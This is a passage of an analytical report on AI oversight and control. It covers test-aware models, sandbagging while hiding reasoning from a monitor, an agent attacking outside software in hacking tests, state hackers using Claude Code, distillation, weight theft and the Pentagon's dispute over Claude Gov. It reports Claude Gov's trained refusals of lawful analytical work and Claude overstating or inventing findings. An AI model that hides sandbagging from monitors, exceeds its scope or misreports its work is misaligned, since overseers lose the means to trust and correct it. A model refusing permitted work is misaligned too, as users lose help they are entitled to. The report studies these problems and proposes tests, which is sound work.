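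It is more worrying when a model recognizes a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, because nobody can correct for that recognition. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Testers therefore cannot conclude that Astra is unaware of a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Astra was following instructions, however, so these experiments don't show that it hides anything on its own initiative.

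More realistic tests help make models less likely to suspect they are being tested. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and Sol. Astra mentioned a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. It received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra's improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on recognising tests, although the models may have recognised some without mentioning it.

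The problem can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges that it could try to solve by attacking outside software projects. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when that suspicion is correct, the results exaggerate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their scope. A model that behaves well whenever it believes a situation is real can therefore still harm someone if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

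Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less when testers are searching for a bypass. If the model gives accurate, dangerous instructions, the bypass worked, whether or not the model detected the test. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may have responded more cautiously than usual if it detected the test.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful test would use the product as customers get it, with every protection on. Several teams would attack it separately, and the testers would publish how many hours each team spent, including the teams that failed. New teams would repeat the exercise after each repair. If the average time to break through rose from hours to thousands of hours, and stayed there when new people tried, the developers' claim to control would be much stronger. If each new team still broke through within a few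 days, developers could claim only that their safeguards delay attackers.

Developers should also arrange some attacks without warning the staff who watch for misuse. They could then measure how many attackers the staff notice and how much dangerous help each attacker gets before losing access. The same measurements for real accounts would be even more useful. If a company's model fails after seven hours but its staff usually stop the attacker within one hour, it has more effective control than a company with a stronger model and nobody watching.

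To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers need to vary what the model believes while keeping its task the same. If it misbehaves equally often whether it thinks the situation is real or a test, testers can largely trust their results. A large difference would mean that they have measured only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. When OpenAI published Astra's results in September, AISI was running follow-up experiments on how much the model's suspicions affected its actions.

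## What a hostile state can obtain, and what developers can then do

AISI's testers needed hours to get past a model's safeguards. A hostile state can employ hundreds of people for years, and it may not have to break the safeguards at all. It can use a hosted service through accounts that hide who is behind them, train its own model on the service's answers, steal the weights, or wait a few months and download an open-weight model of similar ability. The developer has the most control over the use of disguised accounts and almost none over the download of an open-weight model.

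### Misuse of a hosted service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

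Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Human time in that example was at most about 14% of the total, but the hackers controlled the operation because they made the important decisions in those minutes.

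Anthropic's control was mainly its ability to end the campaign after detecting it. Its detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection took days or months.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that November that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also published none of the technical traces that other defenders could have checked against their own records. It did report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to verify its claims, which gives the sceptics some support.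 The 80 to 90% figure also measures a share of the work, and software can do much of the work in an attack without directing it. But even if the model worked less well than Anthropic reported, the confirmed intrusions still happened.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more technical detail. The most serious espionage case was a Russian operation whose methods and targets fit Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products began to detect it. Before Anthropic disrupted the operation, the operators had stolen the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

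Attackers also use models other than Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found in February that they were increasingly using AI to do reconnaissance, deceive people and write malicious software. A developer may have trouble telling whether a state is behind an attacker's account. Skill used to suggest that a state was involved, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month.

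Intent is even harder to judge. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts associated with institutions of adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have contributed to weapons. In two cases involving toxins, the company's biological filter let most of the work through, as intended, because it covers knowledge that would help novices make known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its rules on which countries it serves, which it could enforce without deciding what the research was for.

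The developer therefore has all four abilities on a hosted service, but it is unclear whether it uses them in time. Anthropic rarely reports how long an attacker had access. In one criminal case, the attacker had access for about three weeks through a single stolen key, and a competent intelligence service would presumably be at least as hard to catch.

Developers could publish the date each operation began, the date they noticed it and the number of victims in between. These figures would leave out operations the developers never noticed, but the victims could help to count those. Suppose investigators at hacked organisations independently found 40 intrusions that used a certain developer's model, and the developer had already noticed 30 of them. If the 40 were typical, its detection rate would be about 75%. If it had noticed only four, the rate would be about 10%, and its reports of disrupted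 campaigns would be much less reassuring.

### Copying a model through its answers

A state or company can benefit from a model's answers even when none is harmful. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers a very large number of questions, and a developer trains a weaker "student" model to give similar answers. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability for much less than it would cost to develop independently. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Academics also distil companies' models for research.

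The dispute is about secretly distilling someone else's model. In February 2026, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives. Mahmood, who later testified to the committee, quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek and others used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

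By September Anthropic was accusing more companies and counting far more exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
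| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |

Part of the increase may come from better detection, but Alibaba's case suggests that detection alone achieves little. In June Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). At least 122 million of the exchanges it reported in September were not in that figure, which is more than 40 days of traffic even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Either Anthropic had not yet recognised most of the campaign in June, or it could not stop the campaign afterwards. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

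Chinese officials deny wrongdoing. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, rejected the idea in July that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. In September the ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's questions in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic has since accused SenseTime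 of buying conversations with Claude that resellers had collected.)

The ministry is right that distillation is a normal method, but that does not address Anthropic's further complaint about false identities and stolen payment cards.

Some of the American claims are weakly supported. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence. Anthropic later said that Moonshot had drawn mostly on Opus, a different Claude model. The broader claim that Moonshot distilled Claude is better supported, since Anthropic traced accounts to senior Moonshot staff. But this evidence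 comes from a competitor that also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders have not been able to examine most of it.

On 8 September three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) made a similar accusation. They named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). These may be commercial campaigns that the state tolerates because they suit it, rather than ones it directs. This makes little difference to the developer, because a state can use what its companies build.

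It is harder to say how much the copies gain. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said in Just Security that theft by distillation was "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Some of Shen's experts stressed Kimi K3's own technical innovations, and both explanations could be right. Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from answers that hardly mention those subjects. If other laboratories confirm this, a filter that refused every dangerous question would still not stop student models from gaining the ability to answer such questions, and they would not learn to refuse them.

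The developer can act only while the copier is collecting answers. Each request may look innocent, so Anthropic looks for the same narrow kinds of request across hundreds of accounts. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing as much of the original as it once did, which makes its answers less useful for training, and Anthropic demands proof of identity from users it suspects. Such limits can work, as when Zhipu's researchers gave up trying to extract hacking ability from Fable after its safeguards spoiled their results. They then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought the protections were weaker. Once a copier has its answers, the developer cannot see who uses the model trained on them, retrain that model or switch it off.

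The U.S. government has promised to help developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House warning in April. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would deter Chinese laboratories, and the figures for the following months support his doubt.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides copying Claude, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to it and presented its answers as their own. Anthropic could therefore see surveillance footage of one individual, uploaded by a user who probably worked for the Chinese military, and live credentials for a Russian government database, although neither customer had chosen an American supplier. Governments that worry about what a foreign developer can see have good reason to ask their suppliers where requests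 actually go.

Independent researchers could measure how much this route matters by training two copies of the same student model, one with answers of the kind these companies collected and one without, and comparing them. Repeating the experiment with answers from before and after Anthropic's new defences would show whether the defences work. Anthropic can currently count the exchanges it blocks, but that count is a poor guide to how much ability has leaked.

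### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and no longer needs to send requests to the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security, each based on the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep out.

| RAND level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough effort behind the attack |
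|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

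Some states would surely consider a frontier model worth a top-priority operation, so level 5 is the relevant security level. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach it and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Developers' public claims fall well short of level 5. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this doesn't show that the company meets them. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not states that target it with their most sophisticated methods. It has done more since, including announcing restricted computing clusters this November, a kind of measure that higher levels require. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That figure is harder to interpret,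 because it also means that a company that took security seriously had that many issues to fix. No leading developer appears to have published an outside finding that it meets level 4 or 5.

There is no public evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Paganini (2026), writing about Google's February threat report, said that state-backed hacking groups had not breached frontier models, but this covers only what Google could detect. A theft could go unnoticed because copying the weights leaves the original in place, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

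Developers have one physical advantage, because weights are large. A model made up of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, would take a little over two hours to copy out over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten million bits a second, the same transfer takes more than nine days. Anthropic began introducing such limits in 2025. They give the developer time to notice a theft in progress, but someone still has to act on the warning. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue after their first alert.

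After a theft, the developer has lost all four abilities and may not know it. The state can run the model without logs and train away its refusals. The remaining limits on the state are indirect. It needs enough advanced chips to run a large model for many users, and its opponents may be able to restrict its supply through export controls. The stolen copy also becomes outdated. If the developer keeps its next models safe from theft, the state's advantage may last a year or less, though that could be long enough to do great harm.

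A developer could learn a lot by hiring a team to try to steal its weights. A test at level 4 would need about 100 people for a year and, by RAND's estimate, up to $10 million, a small sum for a company of this size. Only a government could run a convincing test at level 5. If the attackers failed and an outside body published the scope of the attempt, the developer could cite the result as real evidence of its security. A year without a known theft is much weaker evidence, because a theft could have gone undetected.

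### Open weights and how long a capability stays scarce

A state that cannot steal a frontier model can wait for an open-weight model with similar capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best hosted ones. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking alone, where a delay matters particularly for defence.

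OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the usual lag applied, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between early January and early April 2027. A hospital that got access to Astra's defensive functions in November would then have two to five months to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before anyone could download a comparable model, while a hospital still waiting in April would have no head start.

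The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Astra may be further ahead of its rivals in hacking than earlier models were, so its lead could last longer, or a Chinese laboratory may already be close. AISI measured the interval for only two open-weight models, which is little evidence for a forecast.

Restricting access might lengthen the lag, because copiers cannot train on answers they cannot get. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use, but copiers sent many millions of requests to its Opus models. If distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, abilities that exist only in restricted models should take longer to reach open-weight models than abilities that anyone can buy. If both arrive after the same four to seven months, either distillation matters less than Anthropic believes or the copiers have found other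 sources. Epoch AI or AISI could check this over the next year by measuring the lag separately for the two kinds of model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has none of the four abilities over the copies, so it has to build any limits into the model before release. Governments can still prosecute misuse and help potential victims repair their systems, but these measures have little to do with control over the model.

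There is a serious case for open release. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that attempts to restrict AI to a few actors are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse. A company that withholds its model also gains at most the few months of the lag.

Open weights also give users some control that they don't have with hosted services. A ministry with its own copy doesn't have to fear that a supplier will withdraw the model or change its rules, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. It can also keep its requests on its own computers. The customers whose data Moonshot and DeepSeek sent to Claude would have kept that data to themselves by running those companies' published models on their own computers. And researchers can study a model they hold in ways that no hosted service allows.

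Open-weight models are also cheap, and American companies use them. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of Kimi K3's output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable. The programming company Cursor built one of its agents with an earlier Kimi model, and the American developer Thinking Machines used another to generate early training data for its own model. So American developers also train models on Chinese models' answers, though in this case the Chinese developer had published the model's weights.

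These are good arguments for publishing most models. They are weaker for a model that can break into hardened systems without help, because a developer that misjudges the danger cannot take back a published model. A developer that hosts its model can still correct that mistake, and a four-month delay is worth having if defenders use it to repair flaws. When OpenAI or Anthropic gives defenders early access, it could record how many of the serious flaws defenders find have been repaired by the time an open-weight model can find them too. If most have been repaired, the temporary restriction was useful, but if most have not, defenders gained very little from it.

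## Who can see, change or stop a model on government systems

A government that can buy a frontier model from a leading American developer does not have to steal one or wait for open weights. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, at first through the contractor Palantir. When an agency installs a model this way, the copy keeps the developer's training, but other organisations run it. The Pentagon and Anthropic have disagreed in court about how much power this arrangement leaves the developer.

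### What Anthropic can do after delivery

In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could disable or affect Claude during an operation.

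The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025. Judge Lin wrote in an earlier ruling in the case, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret".

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude with training, a usage policy, and software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version of this software. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software cannot block a prompt or affect the answer, even if the prompt violates the usage policy and gets a very high score.

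Once Anthropic has given the finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, because using it doesn't alter its weights. Its answers may become less useful as its knowledge becomes outdated, but the supplier doesn't cause that decline and could not use it against the government.

When Anthropic supplies a new model, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, so the Pentagon can reject a new version and keep the old one. The government did not explain in its record why such tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases.

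These facts rest on declarations from Anthropic, which had an interest in denying that it had a remote switch. But the government had the installed copy, the contractors who ran it and plenty of technical staff, and it offered no evidence to rebut the declarations. It also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The declarations are therefore fairly convincing, although a judge can accept unrebutted evidence without inspecting the servers.

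Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two limits. If he remembered this correctly, it was a large demand, since an officer might need an answer within minutes. But Anthropic could have enforced it only through the contract, because it would not have noticed if the officer didn't call and could not have stopped the model.

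### Why the copy still refused requests

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit was more concerned with the tasks that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), these tasks involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

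The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 are weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the commercial model. That model has active filters as well as trained limits, and the court's account does not establish which stopped the requests. Anthropic stated in its declarations that government customers gave only positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over its terms. This is hard to reconcile with repeated refusals, unless users complained to their contractor or Anthropic did not count refusals it later fixed.

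Anthropic's training can stop a delivered model from doing some tasks even when Anthropic has no access to the model. For example, an analyst might ask Claude Gov to summarise an intercepted call in which two men plan a murder. During training, Anthropic rewarded the model for declining to help with violence, which changed weights throughout the model. The copy on the classified network has the same weights, so it may refuse to summarise the call even though Anthropic never meant to stop analysts from reading intercepts. Nobody at Anthropic would be involved in the refusal or hear about it at the time.

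The Pentagon can't simply delete this tendency, because it is not a separate program. Staff can explain the purpose of the work in the model's standing instructions, which may be enough. They can also try another model or ask Anthropic to train a better one. Hosting the model lets the Pentagon control when and where it runs, but the model still comes with tendencies the Pentagon did not choose.

The reported refusals also had little to do with the two limits Anthropic was defending. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, yet Claude sometimes refused roughly that kind of work, so the Pentagon could lose help that the contract promised. The district court described the two limits as purely contractual, so Anthropic could not be sure of preventing the uses it most objected to.

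Anthropic could try to train those limits into its next model. The appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear such manipulation, myMotherLode reported. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty", given that the company already builds in restrictions.

He is right about Claude's refusals in general, but these two limits would be harder to train in, because a request often doesn't show what the answer will be used for. Someone who asks which vehicles in a photograph are fuel trucks may be choosing targets or planning a relief convoy. A model trained to refuse anything that might serve a forbidden purpose would also refuse much permitted work, and the Pentagon's testers would probably notice this before installing it.

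### The companies in between

Most military users reached Claude through other companies' products, most importantly Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven-related contracts with national-security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. It also reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code. Such a workflow might fetch a set of reports, ask the model to extract names and places, and put the results on a map. Palantir decides how these steps work, so it has a lot of influence over what an officer sees.

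With a contractor in between, the developer also lacks direct access to evidence of how its model is used. The Pentagon's platform partners had accepted Anthropic's usage policy for this work. If Anthropic suspected a breach, it would have to ask the contractor or the Pentagon what had happened, and neither had much reason to help.

Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a contractor, had "questioned" the use of Claude. He was apparently referring to the inquiry to Palantir about the Maduro operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Asking a contractor seems to have been one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how its model was being used, and the Pentagon treated the conversation as a sign of hostility.

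Cloud companies own the machines that the models run on. They run security tests on each new Claude model, and they could physically switch a model off, although their contracts presumably limit when they may do so. They also affect which models a government can use. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that when OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that in March, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon had therefore signed a contract with a replacement supplier before it could use that supplier's models on those systems.

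### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day President Trump banned Claude. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it kept much more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around them, and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government.

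OpenAI criticised other developers for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism fits Claude Gov fairly well. Claude also ran in a cloud, so the main difference between its arrangement and OpenAI's is who operates the safety software.

The contract allows all lawful purposes. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little where those rules don't require human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so relaxing them later would not loosen it. The wording OpenAI published supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date, but less clearly for "Department policy" in general.

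OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only service rules out. This is true of a weapon that must keep working after it loses contact, but one with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

OpenAI obtained stronger language on surveillance three days after signing its Pentagon contract. The added terms rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. This addresses Anthropic's worry that agencies could lawfully combine purchased records. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA cannot use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the added terms cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so they offer less protection if an analyst collects information on Americans while looking for someone else. If the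 Pentagon breaks the contract, OpenAI says it can terminate it.

Google accepted weaker terms in late April, when it extended its Gemini models to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contract states that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, according to CGTN (2026), which cites a report by The Information. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google.

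Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. He seems right about the wording on use, because "should not" is much weaker than "shall not" in a contract. Google can still decline to supply something. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

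Much less is public about xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms on lawful use. xAI's Grok model has since become available on Maven, but the company appears not to have said publicly who maintains the filters there or whether its staff are present.

| Developer | Where the model runs | Filters and monitoring | Developer's staff | Limits in the contract |
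|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before removal | Partner platforms, including a classified cloud | A monitor that cannot intervene and that Anthropic cannot read | Respond to feedback, with no access to the running model | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Cloud only | OpenAI runs and updates them | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | All lawful purposes, with exclusions for deliberate domestic surveillance and some autonomous weapons |
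| Google | Includes classified networks | Google must help adjust them on request | Apparently not public | Any lawful purpose, with a statement that some uses are not intended |
| xAI | Includes classified systems | Apparently not public | Apparently not public | Lawful use |

Michael feared that a supplier could alter a model's behaviour during an operation. The evidence suggests Anthropic could not do this, but OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using its service. An update that wrongly blocked a lawful request could disrupt an operation, just as a refusal from Claude could.

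OpenAI's published account may overstate its power. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the work that Anthropic lost, so his opinion should not count for much. But OpenAI has not explained what would happen if its filters blocked something that the Pentagon considered lawful and urgent. If the filters stayed on, OpenAI would have the kind of veto that Hegseth said no supplier would ever hold. If OpenAI had to turn them off, its limits would depend mainly on the contract and the model's training, much as Anthropic's did.

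### How long it took to remove Claude

A government that hosts a model can restrict it more tightly than the developer does. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained that the unclassified GenAI.mil platform blocked them from building agents or connecting the model to an inbox.

The government could not make Claude into the model it wanted. Nothing in the district court's description suggests that the Pentagon had the rights, data or staff to train Claude further. It received finished models and asked Anthropic for changes. A customer in that position can reject the next version or stop using the model.

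The Pentagon had difficulty removing the model. Its removal order in March covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), components had to comply "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative.

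The order came just after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. US forces used Claude in that war, and Military Times reported in March that some military users were putting off removing it. Others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the order allowed.

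The Pentagon could presumably have switched Claude off on the first day, but it was unwilling to go without the work Claude was doing. A government that delays removing a model for this reason depends on its supplier, even if the supplier cannot change or stop the model. The district court cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had also begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, the month after the designation.

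The 180 days ended at the start of September, before the removal was complete. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, about a month after the deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It also gave that statement to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

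It is less clear when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, several anonymous sources said that Claude was still embedded in Maven and that the Pentagon had used it as late as the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Michael had reason to make the removal look quick, while some of the sources may have preferred Claude or had old information. Both accounts could also be partly true if Palantir had made other models the default and left Claude available for some tasks. Even without the anonymous sources, Michael's own figure shows that the deadline was missed, because a tenth of the work was still unfinished after it had passed.

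Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute with Anthropic. He says Maven users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok faster than both. In March, a contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved since then, and neither Michael nor the contractor gave measurements.

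Having several suppliers will help only if the Pentagon can switch between them quickly. Each model has its own trained refusals, and a workflow written for one may need rewriting and testing before it works with another. If each important Maven workflow works with only one of the models, the Pentagon will depend on several suppliers instead of one.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

It would be fairly easy to check whether Anthropic can alter a delivered model. On delivery, an independent inspector could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number in the file changes. A matching fingerprint six months later would show that nobody had changed the weights. The inspector would also have to fingerprint the software around the model, since changes there could alter an answer without touching the weights. To test for a remote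 switch, the host could cut every outside connection to the model for several weeks, record any attempt to contact it, and see whether it kept working.

The Pentagon could test trained refusals separately by giving several thousand realistic tasks to Claude Gov and its rivals' models, without telling the graders which model produced which answer. It could then publish how often each model refused lawful work while keeping the tasks secret. If Claude refused 5% of lawful tasks and the others refused 0.1%, the Pentagon's operational worry would be well founded. If they all refused about equally often, refusals would be a poor reason for excluding only Claude.

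A clean result would still leave some doubt, as it does in red-team tests. A model that refused none of 3,000 representative tasks could still refuse about ten requests a day if it received 10,000. Random tests would also be likely to miss an undisclosed guardrail that took effect only in rare circumstances, and Lawfare listed undisclosed guardrails among the fears it described. Testers could look for such a guardrail by changing one detail at a time, such as the nationality of a target or whether a strike was real or an exercise. Anthropic could also show cleared inspectors the training instructions and tests it used for Claude Gov. If the inspectors found a limit that Anthropic had not disclosed, much of the district court's reasoning for trusting the company would no longer hold.

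OpenAI could test whether its filters work against the customer. Its cleared staff could arrange for someone to submit a mock request for forbidden surveillance on the classified system, without warning the people who monitor the system. The test would show whether the classifiers caught the request, whether an OpenAI employee heard about it, and whether OpenAI could block it without the Pentagon's consent. Google could publish how many changes to its filters the government had requested and how many Google had made. OpenAI's test results and Google's figures could both be published without revealing an operation.

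The Pentagon's inspector general could check the claim that Claude was removed by searching contractors' logs for requests to Anthropic's models after 5 October, and could count the exemptions Davies granted. The Pentagon could also measure its dependence on the new suppliers by switching off one supplier's models for a day, without notice, during an exercise. If commanders moved their work to another supplier's model within hours, the Pentagon could credibly claim that it did not depend on any single company.

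## Whether officials who approve AI recommendations really decide

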